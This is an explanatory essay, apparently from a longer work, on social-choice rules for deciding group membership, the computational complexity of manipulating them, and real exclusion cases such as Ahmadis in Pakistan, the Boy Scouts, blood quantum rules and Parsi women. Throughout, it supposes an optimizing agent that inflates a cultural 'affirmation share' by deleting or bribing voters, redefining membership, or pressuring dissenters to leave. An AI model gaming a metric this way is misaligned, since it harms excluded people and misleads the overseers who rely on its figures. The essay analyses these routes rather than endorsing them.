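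Kasher and Rubinstein thought that all five axioms were necessary, but Sung and Dimitrov (2005) proved in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"* that symmetry, independence and the liberal principle imply the other two. One of the original counterexamples, a rule for societies with an odd number of people, was meant to satisfy every axiom except consensus, but it breaks the liberal principle. If an odd number of people claim to be J's, the rule makes them the J's, and otherwise it picks the people who don't claim to be. When nobody claims to be a J, the number is zero, which is even, so the rule makes everyone a J.

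Kasher and Rubinstein call their analysis "a purely logical exercise", and it doesn't prove that cultures ought to use self-identification. Anyone who objects to self-identification can use the analysis to look for the axiom they reject.

### When the group can't include everyone

In Kasher and Rubinstein's second theorem, everyone's list of J's must include some members of the society and exclude others, and so must the official list. Independence is also stricter, so a person's status depends only on opinions about that person and not on who else is a J. The only rules that satisfy both consensus and strict independence under these conditions are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's list becomes the official list whatever anyone else thinks.

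The liberal rule satisfies both axioms but can produce a forbidden list. If each of three people names only themselves, the rule makes all three of them J's. Majority voting has the same problem. If person 1 names 1 and 2, person 2 names 1 and 3, and person 3 names 2 and 3, each gets two votes out of three, so all three are J's.

Saporiti (2011), in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*, gives a more direct proof, using the example of countries that judge which of them are democracies. He shows that if a coalition of several countries can settle the matter when all the others disagree, some smaller coalition within it can too. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single country that can settle the matter alone.

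If one person dictated who belongs, an optimizer could manipulate membership by winning over that person alone. A society can avoid such a dictatorship by accepting a rule that might one day make everyone or no one a member. For most cultures this seems a minor concession, since it is hard to imagine a whole country claiming to be Sikh.

### Consent rules and rules with a starting core

In 2003 the economists Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a family of rules between pure self-identification and majority voting. Yang and Dimitrov (2018), in *How hard is it to control a group?*, define these consent rules by two numbers, s and t:

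- A person who claims membership is a member if and only if at least s people, counting the person, accept them.
- A person who denies being a member is a non-member if and only if at least t people, counting the person, agree.

When s and t are both 1, this is the liberal rule. In a society of n people, where n is odd, setting both numbers to (n + 1) ÷ 2 gives majority voting. If s is 3, a hybrid member whose husband is the only other person to accept her has two supporters, including herself, and isn't counted as a member. If t is 2, a man who says he has left the culture is still a member until somebody else agrees.

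Samet and Schmeidler also required that s + t be no more than n + 2. Without this limit, people could sometimes get in by denying that they belong. Suppose s and t are both 4 in a society of four people, and a man claims membership with the support of two others. Counting himself, he has three of the four supporters he needs, so he is out. If he instead denies being a member, only he and one other person reject him, and it takes four to keep him out, so he is in.

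Other rules build up the membership in rounds. The consensus-start rule, which comes from earlier work by Kasher, begins with the people whom everyone in the society accepts. It then adds anyone whom at least one member accepts, and repeats this step until nobody new qualifies. The liberal-start rule works the same way but begins with everyone who claims membership.

The consensus-start rule satisfies all five axioms except the liberal principle. Kasher wanted a method based on fairness alone. Kasher and Rubinstein suggest that fairness calls for self-determination in some groups, such as political ones, but not in others, such as professions. They also admit that it is hard to justify starting with the people everyone accepts rather than some other set, such as those who claim membership, so the circularity now lies in the choice of founders.

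The consensus-start rule also has a practical weakness. *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* (Junker, 2022) observes that rules of this kind often produce either an empty group or a very large one. The rule yields no founders if every candidate faces at least one objection, but once there is a founder, each newcomer needs only one member's acceptance.

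### Adding, deleting and partitioning people

Yang and Dimitrov imagine an outsider who wants certain people to be members and can't change anyone's opinions. The outsider can try three things:

- **Adding** up to k people to the society, whose opinions then count.
- **Deleting** up to k people from it, though not the people the outsider wants as members.
- **Partitioning** the society into two parts. The rule selects members within each part separately, and then again among the people who got through.

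A rule is immune to one of these methods if it can never turn a non-member into a member. Otherwise the question is how hard it is to work out whom to add or delete, or where to divide the society. The problem is easy, in the technical sense, if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of people. It is NP-hard if such an algorithm would also solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. Yang and Dimitrov obtained these results, with NP-hard problems marked "hard":

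| Rule | Adding | Deleting | Partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal rule (s = 1, t = 1) | immune | immune | immune |
| Consent, s = 1, t = 2 | immune | easy | hard |
| Consent, s = 1, t = 3 or more | immune | hard | hard |
| Consent, s = 2 or more, t = 1 | hard | immune | immune |
| Consent, s = 2 or more, t = 2 | hard | easy | hard |
| Consent, s = 2 or more, t = 3 or more | hard | hard | hard |
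| Consensus-start rule | hard | easy | unknown |
| Liberal-start rule | hard | immune | immune |

Much of the table follows from two observations. The first is that adding people can't reduce the number who reject someone. If s is 1, the only people left out are those who deny being members and have enough others agreeing with them, so adding people can't get them in. The second is that deleting people can't give anyone more supporters. If t is 1, everyone left out either denies being a member or has too few supporters, so deleting other people can't get them in.

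Partitioning can admit someone whom everyone rejects. Suppose t is 2 and there are three people, each of whom rejects everyone, including themselves. Without partitioning, nobody is a member. Now put person 1 in one part and persons 2 and 3 in the other. Person 1 receives only their own rejection, which is one too few to exclude them, so they reach the final round. Persons 2 and 3 reject themselves and each other, so both are out. Person 1 is then alone in the final round and becomes the only member. An agent could do something similar by reorganising a community into branches that each draw up a membership list.

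Deletion is easy under the consensus-start rule, as a society of four people can show. Each row gives one person's opinions:

| | of person 1 | of person 2 | of person 3 | of person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Person 2 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Person 3 | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Person 4 | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |

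Everyone except person 4 accepts person 1, and each of the others has at least one opponent, so there is no founder and there are no members. If an agent deletes person 4, the remaining three all accept person 1, who becomes the founder. Person 1 accepts person 2, who joins in the next round. Neither of them accepts person 3, so the procedure stops with two members. If those two identify with the culture in its present form and person 3 does not, the affirmation share is 100%.

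An agent with other aims could delete persons 1 and 2 instead. Persons 3 and 4 both accept person 3, so person 3 becomes the founder. Person 3 rejects person 4 and is therefore the only member. Nobody changes their mind about anyone in either case.

An agent can find the right deletions in a larger society by taking each person in turn as a possible founder, deleting everyone who rejects that person, and checking whether the people it wants become members. In a society of 1,000, this takes at most 1,000 attempts. The method always works because any successful set of deletions leaves at least one founder, so the set must include everyone who rejected that founder. Yang and Dimitrov prove that deleting only those people is enough.

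If a rule gives every individual a veto over the founders, an agent has a reason to get rid of anyone who uses that veto.

### Taking membership away

An agent that wants dissenters off the roll has the opposite aim to Yang and Dimitrov's outsider. This is known as destructive control. Later researchers studied it together with bribery, in which the agent pays or persuades people to change their opinions of others and of themselves. Junker (2022), in *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification*, brings the results together:

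| Rule | Adding | Deleting | Partitioning | Bribery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal rule (s = 1, t = 1) | immune | immune | immune | easy |
| Consent, s = 1, t = 2 or more | hard | immune | immune | hard |
| Consent, s = 2, t = 1 | immune | easy | hard | hard |
| Consent, s = 2, t = 2 or more | hard | easy | hard | hard |
| Consent, s = 3 or more, t = 1 | immune | hard | hard | hard |
| Consent, s = 3 or more, t = 2 or more | hard | hard | hard | hard |
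| Consensus-start rule | hard | easy | unknown | easy |
| Liberal-start rule | immune | easy | easy | easy |

For consent rules, the results on adding, deleting and partitioning follow from the earlier table. Exchanging s and t and reversing every opinion turns the problem of making someone a non-member into the problem of making them a member.

When s is 2, a dissenter who claims membership needs only one other supporter, so to exclude the dissenter, the agent has to delete all their supporters. The agent can easily work out whom to delete, but doing so may not be worthwhile. Suppose the example community uses this rule, its affirmation share is 70%, and a dissenter's supporters all identify with the culture in its present form. Removing the dissenter and two supporters raises the share by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, and removing the dissenter and three supporters lowers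 it. Dissenters with many such supporters are therefore fairly safe from this method, but it can still be used against dissenters supported only by other dissenters.

Under the consensus-start and liberal-start rules, anyone who isn't a founder belongs only through a chain of acceptances from a founder. To exclude such a person, the agent has to break every chain that leads to them. For a hybrid member who married in, that might mean deleting only a spouse and a sister-in-law. Under the consensus-start rule, the agent must also make sure the deletions don't create new founders.

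Bribery is the only method that works against the liberal rule, and it is easy to plan because the agent has to influence the person whose membership is in question. If the agent persuades or frightens a dissenter into saying "I am not one of you", the dissenter no longer counts as a member, even if their opinion of the culture hasn't improved.

Some of the entries marked "hard" are hard only if s or t can grow with the society. With s = 1, an agent can plan the bribery by trying every group of up to t people, since t people who reject everyone are always enough to provide the required rejections. This takes on the order of n^(t + 2) steps. If t stays at 2 however large the society becomes, that is n^4, which counts as easy. The problem is hard only if t can grow. Likewise, when t = 1, getting people in is hard only if s can grow, and Junker corrects an earlier paper that called that problem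 easy without requiring s to stay fixed.

The agent may also be able to pay to change single opinions instead of buying all of a person's opinions, which researchers call microbribery. Excluding someone this way is easy under every rule in the table. Suppose s is 3 and a woman who claims membership has five supporters, counting herself. The agent can turn three of the other four against her, leaving her with two, which is too few. If t is low enough, the agent can exclude her by changing only her own opinion of herself.

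Under the consensus-start and liberal-start rules, it is computationally hard for an agent to work out which single opinions to buy to get particular people in when it doesn't care who else becomes a member. If the agent instead wanted one exact list of members, it could easily compute the cheapest way to get it.

### What immunity and hardness protect

The liberal rule is immune to adding, deleting and partitioning because nobody's status depends on anyone else. This immunity protects individuals' status but not the affirmation share. Suppose the example community adopts the liberal rule and all 1,000 people claim membership, including the dissenters, who think the culture is theirs even though they reject its present form. An agent can still raise the share by removing the dissenters from the society, or by bringing in compliant converts who claim membership and say yes. Neither action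 changes the status of any original member who remains, so the immunity theorem still holds.

The standard definition of destructive control excludes this sort of removal, because the agent may not delete the people it wants to disqualify. Junker writes in his survey that this restriction could be justified because the attacker wants those people disqualified, not simply deleted. Either outcome would satisfy an agent trying to raise the affirmation share. Junker relaxes the restriction in his later thesis, which brings the model closer to expulsion.

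The liberal rule also has the same problem as Phinney's scale if the community uses one question, such as "Do you belong to this culture?", both to decide who is a member and to measure how the culture is doing. The share of members who identify with the culture is then 100% as long as one member remains. Membership has to depend on a different answer from the one the measure counts.

Consent rules slow admissions more, but not if the newcomers cooperate. With s = 3, a convert needs two supporters besides themselves. Two existing members who agree to vouch for anyone can bring in any number of converts. If newcomers' opinions count as soon as they arrive, three of them can vouch for one another without any existing member. The community could count only the opinions of people who were already members, but then it would again need to say who they were.

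Hardness gives weaker protection than immunity. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, but many individual cases may be easy. When the budget is small, an agent can also try every option. There are about 500,000 ways to delete up to two people from a society of 1,000, and about 167 million ways to delete up to three. A computer can check them all in either case. For up to 125 deletions, the number of possibilities has more than 160 digits, which is too many to check.

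Yang and Dimitrov show that adding and deleting people under consent rules become manageable when the agent cares about the status of only a few people. Suppose it wants to get three people in. Each of the others either accepts or rejects each of the three, so there are only eight possible combinations of opinions. People with the same combination are interchangeable, so the agent only has to decide how many with each combination to delete. Junker reports a similar result for getting a few people out.

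Partitioning doesn't have this shortcut, and it remains hard for some consent rules even when the agent wants only one person in. But many bodies that decide on membership are small, and a council of 20 people can be split in two in only about half a million ways.

The hard problems arise when an agent has to change people's status through a rule it can't override, so an agent with direct authority over the membership roll doesn't face them.

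### More than two cultures

The rules so far class each person as either a member or not, which doesn't suit hybrid members or a census with many categories. Britain's 2011 census had 18 ethnic categories and China's 2010 census had 56. Cho and Ju (2017), in *Multinary group identification*, consider three or more groups, with each person belonging to exactly one. They require that membership of a group depend only on opinions about who belongs to that group. If some people think a man is not Māori, for example, whether they regard him as Samoan or Chinese shouldn't affect who counts as Māori.

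If nobody's group is fixed regardless of opinions, this requirement leaves only what Cho and Ju call one-vote rules. Under such a rule, each person's group depends on a single opinion, which could be a dictator's opinion of that person, the person's opinion of themselves, or one neighbour's opinion of another. If the rule must also treat everyone alike and there are at least three people, only the liberal rule is left. Cho and Ju see this as a formal justification for letting people choose their own ethnicity in a census. Britain's statistics office had defended the practice on the grounds that ethnicity is subjectively meaningful to the person concerned.

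A consent rule conflicts with Cho and Ju's requirement because it has to assign rejected applicants to some group. Suppose a woman says she is Māori but has too few supporters, and the rule makes her Samoan by default. Whether she is Samoan then depends on what people think about her being Māori, which the requirement forbids.

The problem disappears if people may belong to no group or to several. The woman can then fail to become Māori without joining another group, and some versions of the consent rules satisfy the requirement. So the theorem supports self-identification only where everyone belongs to exactly one group, which is not true of New Zealand's census or of how hybrid members live.

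Kasher and Rubinstein reach a different result for rules that sort people into any number of unnamed groups, based on everyone's views about which people belong together. If the rule must respect unanimous views that two people belong together, and must treat each pair separately, the only possible rules are oligarchies, in which two people are grouped together if and only if every member of some fixed set of people thinks they belong together. If a body of elders had this power, a single elder could separate a hybrid member from either side of the family by objecting.

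Craven (2022), in *Self-designation and group allocation*, also puts each person in exactly one category but weakens several of the original axioms. For instance, he allows that moving one person to another category may lead to moving someone else whom people think of as similar. Self-designation is still the only rule that meets all his conditions, so anyone who says that a census based on it gives the wrong numbers must reject at least one of them.

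Craven thinks accountability, his version of the liberal principle, is the condition most open to objection. If someone places herself in one category and the rule puts her in another, it must put somebody else in the category she chose. The rule's defenders can then tell her that the other person had a better claim and that the two of them were too different to share the category. Accountability is a poor principle for marking group projects, where a student who gives herself a distinction shouldn't receive it merely because nobody else did. Craven finds it more acceptable for a census, where rejecting it means holding that a category may be better left empty than filled by someone who claims to belong there.

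The choice of rule also affects whether an agent can move hybrid members between cultures to raise both averages. Under the liberal rule, the agent has to persuade these members to describe themselves differently. Under a plurality rule, which puts each person in the group that gets the most votes, the agent can influence or remove the voters instead. Suppose a hybrid member and two relatives say she belongs to culture P, while two neighbours say she belongs to culture Q. If the agent removes the two relatives from the society, she moves to Q by two votes to one, against her wishes. If people may belong to more than one culture, P and Q can each apply their own rule, and she could end up in both, one or neither, depending on who vouches for her.

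## Excluding dissenters and people of mixed culture

An agent with authority over a membership roll can remove people from it. Some names should come off because members die or leave, so judging a removal requires knowing what kind of person the agent removed.

### Dissenters, leavers and outsiders

Suppose three people who live near the example community would all say no if asked whether its culture in its present form is theirs. One is a woman who attends every ceremony and thinks women should lead them. Another is a man who grew up in the community, moved to the nearest city and no longer considers himself a member. The third is a shopkeeper who came from elsewhere and never joined. The woman is a dissenter, and the measure is meant to record answers like hers. The other two don't belong on the roll, so a clerk who finds their names there and deletes them makes the share more accurate.

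An agent that wants a higher share has a reason to describe the woman as if she were like one of the men. It could say that she has left the culture in spirit, or that nobody with her opinions ever really belonged. Knowing whether the person claims to belong and who ended their membership would settle most such cases. A list of current members doesn't include this information, but a separate register of removals could, if each entry gave the date, the person who asked for the removal and any objection from the person removed.

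Some cases would stay unclear even then. A man whom the elders publicly humiliated might write that he wants nothing more to do with them. Under the liberal rule he has left, because he says so, but he might still be a member if the elders had treated him decently.

### Expulsion, redefinition and pressure to leave

The most direct way to exclude dissenters is to expel them. The head of the Dawoodi Bohras, a Shia Muslim community with many members in western India, can excommunicate people, and in 1962 India's Supreme Court struck down a Bombay law that had banned the practice. Expulsion is fairly easy to detect because it has a date, somebody decided on it, and the person expelled usually knows and can protest.

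An agent can also redefine membership so that people who dissent no longer count as members. The philosopher Antony Flew described this move in the 1970s and called it "no true Scotsman". In his story, a Scotsman reads in the newspaper about a sex offender in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. He then reads about a worse offender in Aberdeen and, rather than admit he was wrong, says that no true Scotsman would do it. No counterexample can disprove this new claim, because he now decides who is a Scotsman partly by how people behave.

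If only people who recognise the culture as theirs count as true members, the affirmation share is 100% whatever anyone else thinks. A strict definition can still be legitimate, as when a vegetarian society says that no true vegetarian eats beef, because that was its criterion from the start. The Scotsman in Flew's example changed his criterion after meeting a counterexample, so it matters when a definition was adopted as well as what it contains.

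Redefining membership suits an optimizer better than expelling members. A one-sentence change to the definition can exclude any number of people, including people not yet born, without the optimizer having to identify each dissenter.

The remaining method is to make staying so difficult or unpleasant that dissenters choose to leave. This requires no change to the membership roll or the definition of a member, and the people who leave will appear in the records as having left voluntarily.

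### Ahmadis in Pakistan

Ahmadis belong to a religious movement that Mirza Ghulam Ahmad founded in Punjab in 1889, and they call themselves Muslims. Most regard Ahmad as a prophet subordinate to Muhammad, while a smaller branch, the Lahori group, regards him as a reformer. Mainstream Muslim doctrine holds that there can be no prophet after Muhammad.

In 1974 Pakistan's National Assembly spent a month examining Ahmadi beliefs and then amended the constitution. According to *A heresy inquisition in the National Assembly and the Islamisation of Pakistan* (Moin, 2023), the goal was to excommunicate the Ahmadis and establish Pakistan as a genuine Islamic state.

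The *Constitution (Second Amendment) Act, 1974*, as printed in the Gazette of Pakistan, added "persons of Quadiani group or the Lahori group (who call themselves 'Ahmadis')" to Article 106's list of religious minorities with reserved seats in provincial assemblies, which already included Christians and Hindus. It also amended Article 260 to say that anyone who does not believe in the absolute finality of Muhammad's prophethood, or who accepts a later claimant as a prophet or religious reformer, is not a Muslim for the purposes of the constitution or the law. Without the words "or religious reformer", this definition might not have covered the Lahori group.

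The amendment took a belief on which Ahmadis differ from other Muslims and made it a condition of being Muslim, so Ahmadis' own claim to be Muslims no longer had any legal weight. It didn't accuse any individual or require individual hearings.

The definition still affects who can vote and how. Pakistan used to register Muslims and non-Muslims as separate electorates. In 2002 it returned to a single electoral roll, but according to *Ahmadis and Elections in Pakistan*, a page on a site that documents the persecution of Ahmadis, the military government then ordered Muslim voters to sign a declaration that Muhammad was the final prophet. Officials were to remove from the joint roll anyone who refused to sign, and Ahmadis were put on a supplementary list as non-Muslims.

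Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that the Elections Act of 2017 kept these provisions. If someone files an objection about a voter, the election commission can summon that voter to declare that they are not Ahmadi. Citizens of every other religion share one list, while Ahmadis can vote if they register on a separate one, but that would mean accepting the label of non-Muslim. Human Rights Watch concludes that more than 500,000 people have in practice lost the right to vote. Dawn's *Ahmadis dissociate themselves from polls* (2024) reports that before the general election of February 2024, a community representative told Pakistani newspapers that Ahmadis would take no part while the separate list, headed "Qadiani men/women", existed.

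A poll asking the Muslims on Pakistan's joint roll whether the official account of Islam was theirs would miss people who reject the official view of prophethood, because rejecting it takes a person off that roll. Half a million people are about 0.2% of Pakistan's population of some 240 million, so leaving them out could raise a national share by only about a fifth of a percentage point. Redefinition has had severe consequences for Ahmadis. Nobody has suggested that Pakistan's legislators had such a figure in mind.

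### The Curley effect

James Michael Curley served four terms as mayor of Boston between 1914 and 1950. His supporters were mostly poor and Irish, and his opponents were richer and often of English descent. In *The Curley Effect*, Glaeser and Shleifer argue that he used inflammatory speeches and wasteful spending on his supporters to encourage richer citizens to leave the city. The paper opens with an anecdote from early in the First World War, in which a British officer asks Curley whether he may recruit Bostonians of British descent, and Curley tells him to take every one of them.

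Boston stagnated, but the electorate became friendlier to Curley. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a mayor who damages the city's economy can benefit electorally because voters can move away, whereas in more standard models of political competition he should lose votes. If a policy hurts everyone but hurts the mayor's opponents more, enough of them may leave to raise his share of the vote. He may therefore prefer a poorer city if that improves his chance of winning.

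The historical evidence is less clear-cut than the model. People had other reasons to leave Boston, and it is hard to show that Curley was trying to drive out opponents rather than just rewarding his own voters. He also lost several mayoral elections, so if that was his strategy, it didn't secure his hold on office.

Still, whatever the mayor intended, any affirmation share rises when people who say yes leave at a lower rate than everyone else, even if many of both leave. To reach 80%, the example community must lose 125 of the 300 members who don't say yes if the other 700 all stay, and 143 if a tenth of the 700 leave. It could even lose half of the people who say yes and still reach 80%, provided that at least 213 of the other 300 left too. If exactly 213 left, the community would shrink from 1,000 members to 437, of whom 350 say yes.

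A preservation agent could use much milder policies than a mayor. It might raise the membership fee, hold meetings during working hours or make a two-hour ceremony last all day. These changes would probably be hardest on dissenters, who get less out of the ceremonies, and on hybrid members, who also have another family's festivals to attend.

### Sunder's case for dissenters

Communities that exclude dissenters often rely on the law, either to back the exclusion or to stop the state from interfering with it. In *Cultural dissent*, the legal scholar Madhavi Sunder objects to this reliance. She observes that societies are becoming more alike while disagreement within each of them grows. Gay Irish Americans, for example, want to march in a St Patrick's Day parade under a banner identifying them as both, and Muslim feminists offer new readings of the Koran. These people want to stay in their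 cultures and change what belonging means, rather than leave for a more liberal culture.

Leaders who fear that their culture is dissolving ask for legal rights to protect it, including the right to exclude people. Sunder calls the legal approach that favors such requests "cultural survival." She objects that cultures have always changed through members who broke the rules and argued with their elders. Legal boundaries are much harder to shift than social ones, which give way under enough pressure. If a court enforces the leaders' account of the culture, it freezes the culture in that form and ends an argument the dissenters might have won.

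Sunder compares this with copyright. When digital copying threatened the owners of creative works, legislators gave them new protections that, in her view, left them with more control than they had before. Cultural leaders could likewise gain more power over members than their predecessors ever had. She wants courts to ask whether a culture's self-appointed guardians are shutting other members out of deciding what the culture means.

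Her central case concerns James Dale, an assistant scoutmaster in New Jersey. The Boy Scouts revoked his membership in 1990 after learning that he was gay, and he sued under the state's anti-discrimination law. New Jersey's highest court ruled for him, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four in *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000). It held that forcing the Scouts to admit him would violate their right of expressive association, the freedom to join with others to promote a point of view.

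The decision depended on what the Scouts' view was. According to UC Davis' *Law Should Protect Dissent Within Cultural Groups*, a summary of Sunder's article, she criticises the majority for relying on a 22-year-old official memo and the leadership's legal briefs. Current members and sponsoring groups had submitted briefs in favour of gay members, but these didn't sway the court. Chemerinsky and Fisk make a similar criticism. An organisation normally develops its message by deliberating internally, stating it publicly and recruiting people who agree with it. They argue that the court cut this process short by requiring judges to accept the leaders' description, at the expense of the many scouts who understood Scouting differently.

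Defenders of freedom of association reply that a group must be able to choose its members to control its message. If a law made a small temperance society admit brewers, the brewers could outvote the founders and abolish the pledge. The freedom is most valuable to unpopular groups, and the ruling that protected the Scouts would also protect a gay rights group from having to appoint an opponent of gay rights as one of its leaders. Some legal scholars would protect association as a liberty in itself, whether or not a group has a message.

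Another part of the reply is that dissenters may leave and found their own group. This is a good answer when they can find what they want elsewhere. A boy who wants to camp and tie knots has alternatives to the Scouts, but someone whose family has worshipped at one kind of temple for centuries cannot easily start another.

Asking courts to help also creates a problem for Sunder. A judge who orders a group to keep a dissenter has to decide that the dissenter's presence doesn't contradict what the group stands for. The judge is then ruling on the culture's meaning, just as in a ruling for the leaders. Sunder could answer that keeping the dissenter at least lets the argument continue, whereas expulsion ends it.

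The later history of the Scouts counts against the strongest version of her claim. They won the right to exclude gay members, but admitted gay boys from 2014 and gay adult leaders from 2015. So the leaders' legal victory didn't permanently stop the organisation from changing, though thirteen years passed before it changed its policy even for boys. The right to exclude people also doesn't settle how to measure unity afterwards. One can believe that the Scouts were entitled to remove Dale without treating his absence as evidence that members had come to agree.

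### Rules about descent

Members of mixed culture may fully agree with the culture. A community can still exclude them through ancestry rules that apply from birth, regardless of their views.

A descent quota requires a minimum fraction of ancestry from the group. Many Native American tribes use one, known as blood quantum. A child's fraction is the average of the parents' fractions:

child's fraction = (mother's fraction + father's fraction) ÷ 2

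If one parent has no ancestry from the group, the child's fraction of group ancestry is half the other parent's. If someone whose fraction is 1 marries out, and each generation of descendants does the same, the descendants' fractions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Under a minimum of 1/4, the grandchildren qualify but the great-grandchildren don't. Lowering the minimum to 1/8 postpones the exclusion by one generation. With a minimum of 1/2^k, descendants qualify for k generations, and later generations are excluded however closely they follow the culture's customs.

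The Minnesota Chippewa Tribe, a federation of six Ojibwe bands in northern Minnesota, has such a rule. Its constitution defines the basic roll as the people of Minnesota Chippewa descent on a list from April 1941. Their children born by July 1961 could join with any fraction of Minnesota Chippewa ancestry, provided that someone applied for them in time. People born later need at least a quarter, and only ancestry from the tribe itself counts. Suppose a mother's ancestry is a quarter Minnesota Chippewa and three-quarters from Red Lake, a nearby Ojibwe nation outside the federation, and the father's is entirely from Red Lake. Their child has only Ojibwe ancestors but is 1/8 Minnesota Chippewa, which is too little to join.

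The 1961 date can also leave an older sibling on the roll and a younger one off it. In *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe members voting on whether to continue blood quantum* (MPR News, 2022), one father said that his children had clans and names and knew who they were, and that only the enrollment office didn't know who they were.

A one-parent descent rule passes membership through only the father or only the mother. Traditional Jewish law uses the mother. The Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico used the father in mixed marriages, and a member challenged that rule in the US Supreme Court case *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*. Such a rule fully accepts some children of mixed marriages and rejects others with the same proportion of ancestry. If men and women marry out at the same rate and have the same number of children, it excludes half of the children of mixed marriages.

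A form that lets people name only one culture can also exclude hybrid members. Suppose 75 of the example community's 150 hybrid members put down their other culture. The roll shrinks to 925 people, and the 700 who say yes now make up 75.7% of it. If the form also drops the "partly" option and the other 75 hybrid members settle for yes, the share rises to 83.8%, and the community passes because of how the form was designed.

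Letting people report several identities doesn't help if the statistics ignore those who do. *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe Population Projections* (MartinRogers and Gillaspy, 2014) reports that the US Census Bureau didn't collect tribal affiliation from people who identified with more than one race. Chippewa bands across the United States had 188,795 enrolled members, but a Census Bureau survey showed only 117,149 Chippewa people whose sole race was American Indian. Even if all of them were enrolled, 71,646 enrolled members, or 38%, were missing from the tribal count.

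A descent quota turns away people who identify with a group and want to join it, unlike ethnic attrition, which removes people who no longer identify with the group.

### Projections for the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe

MartinRogers and Gillaspy projected the tribe's membership to the end of the century under the existing rule and four alternatives. For the rules based on blood quantum, they divided the 41,110 members of 2013 into groups by age and sex. They then moved each group forward five years at a time, subtracting expected deaths and adding expected births. They didn't need to account for migration, because members who move away remain members.

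To find out how many babies could enrol, the researchers surveyed 785 members about their own and their children's ancestry. Among children born to mothers in the tribe, 48.6% had the required quarter. American Indian women in Minnesota were having an average of 2.54 children each, so only about 1.23 of them would be eligible, compared with the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population steady. The projections give these memberships:

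| Minimum ancestry | Members in 2098 |
|---|---|
| 1/4 from the tribe (existing rule) | 8,993 |
| 1/4, also counting other Ojibwe ancestry | 10,625–19,934 |
| 1/4, also counting any recognised US tribe or Canadian First Nation | 12,141–20,063 |
| 1/8 from the tribe | 42,663–53,781 |
| Any descent from the 1941 roll | just over 120,000 to over 200,000 |

In the middle three rows, the lower figure assumes that nobody alive today would enrol because of the new rule, and the higher figure adds people who might. Under the existing rule, membership would fall by 78%. Nearly half of the remaining members would be 65 or older late in the century, compared with just over a tenth in 2013.

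These figures are rough. The number of people who might newly enrol depends on proportions that MartinRogers and Gillaspy call arbitrary. Their method for blood quantum, as they describe it, counts births to enrolled mothers, so it seems to miss eligible children whose only enrolled parent is the father. That would make the decline look too steep. The projection for the 1/8 rule shows membership growing from the late 2050s onwards, which is hard to reconcile with only about 1.67 qualifying children per woman. The projection for descent from the 1941 roll uses another method and a much lower birth rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. None of these problems makes it likely that a 1/4 rule could sustain the tribe's numbers.

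The neighbouring Red Lake Nation also commissioned projections. Red Lake Nation News (2022) told members that their nation could have fewer than 1,500 people by 2122 if it kept its own 1/4 rule, and that counting other tribes' ancestry wouldn't prevent this. Wilder Research (2024), which carried out both studies, later corrected the Red Lake projections.

Nobody has published an affirmation share for the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe, but the projections show how one could mislead. Suppose that in 2098, 90% of people with at least a quarter of the tribe's ancestry say the culture is theirs, and 70% of those with between an eighth and a quarter do. These percentages are invented, although studies of Hispanic and Asian Americans have likewise found lower identification among people with mixed ancestry. With the lower projections, the two rules compare as follows:

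| | 1/4 rule | 1/8 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 8,993 | 42,663 |
| Members who say yes | 8,094 | 31,663 |
| Affirmation share | 90% | 74% |

If the target were 80%, the strict rule would meet it and the more inclusive rule would not, even though almost four times as many people say yes under the inclusive rule. An agent that reported only the share who say yes could keep defending the 1/4 rule even as the number of people who qualify under it fell almost to zero.

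The tribe had different reasons for its blood quantum rule, which it adopted in the early 1960s under pressure from the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs, according to MPR News' *Chippewa Tribe members vote to eliminate blood quantum* (2022). Some members who want to keep the rule today worry about sharing the tribe's money and other resources. In a story carried by WKAR (2022), the tribe's president, Cathy Chavers, said that some citizens of the bands that pay each member a monthly share of casino revenue don't want a larger roll. Others fear that the tribe's resources won't be enough for more members. In the survey for the projections, 73 people wrote comments in favour of lowering the requirement, 39 preferred descent or something similar, and 41 wanted to keep the rule as it was.

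In the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe's 2022 advisory referendum, 64% of nearly 7,800 voters favoured dropping the blood quantum requirement for membership, and 57% thought each band should set its own rule. Fewer than a quarter of the roughly 32,500 eligible voters took part, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe citizens vote to remove blood requirement for membership*, and the vote didn't change the constitution. Only existing members could vote, so the children the rule excludes had to rely on their relatives' votes.

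### Parsi women who marry out

The Parsis are Zoroastrians whose ancestors came to India from Persia more than a thousand years ago. India's census count of Parsis fell from about 115,000 in 1941, before Partition, to 69,601 in 2001 and 57,264 in 2011. Late marriage, small families and emigration account for much of the decline, so the community's rules about intermarriage explain at most part of it.

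Parsi membership rules favour men. In 1908 the Bombay High Court took the Parsi community to include the initiated children of Parsi fathers and foreign mothers, but not the children of Parsi mothers and foreign fathers. Some local Parsi trusts also stop treating a woman as Parsi if she marries a non-Parsi, but don't apply this rule to men.

Goolrokh Gupta, a Parsi by birth, married a Hindu under the Special Marriage Act, which lets people of different religions marry without either converting. A Parsi trust in Gujarat barred women in her position from its religious buildings. Supreme Court Observer's *Parsi Excommunication* lists among the questions in her case whether the Gujarat High Court was right that a woman's religious identity depends on her father before marriage and on her husband afterwards. On that view, Gupta is an outsider rather than a dissenter or a hybrid member, even though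 she believes she is a Zoroastrian.

Her appeal became part of a larger case about religious freedom and the power of religious groups over their members. The main dispute is over women's entry to the Hindu temple at Sabarimala in Kerala, and the case also covers the Dawoodi Bohras' power to excommunicate. Nine Supreme Court judges heard the Parsi arguments on 5 May 2026. The Leaflet's *Sabarimala Reference* reports that Darius Khambata, representing a Parsi woman who had married a Hindu, argued that no religion can take away a believing woman's faith because of her marriage. Rediff's *Interfaith marriage no ground to excommunicate Parsi women* (2026) reports that the judges remarked during the hearing, but did not rule, that excommunicating Parsi women for marrying out was discriminatory on its face.

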